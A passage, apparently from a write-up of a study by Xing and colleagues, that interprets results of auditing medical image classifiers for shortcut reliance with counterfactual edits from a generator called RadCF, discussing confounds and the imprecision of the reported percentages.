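| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 7% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 25% | 10% |
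| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 59% | 12% |

The second column follows from the numbers of images in the training sets. The last two columns are further evidence that the predictions changed because the classifier relied on direction. If the changes came mainly from the generator's side effects, adding edited images to the training set should not have reduced them so much.

A classifier could also pass the audit by adapting to the generator's quirks, so Xing and colleagues used different versions of RadCF for the training images and the audit. The two versions share much of their design, so a completely different generator would have been a stronger check.

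The percentages are not very precise. Ordinary classifiers at the highest level changed 47% of their predictions in one experiment and 59% in the other, and the five training runs behind the 59% had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

A developer who has only one finished classifier would find these figures harder to use. If reversing the direction changes 20% of its predictions, the developer can't tell how much of the change comes from a shortcut and how much from the generator altering the fluid.
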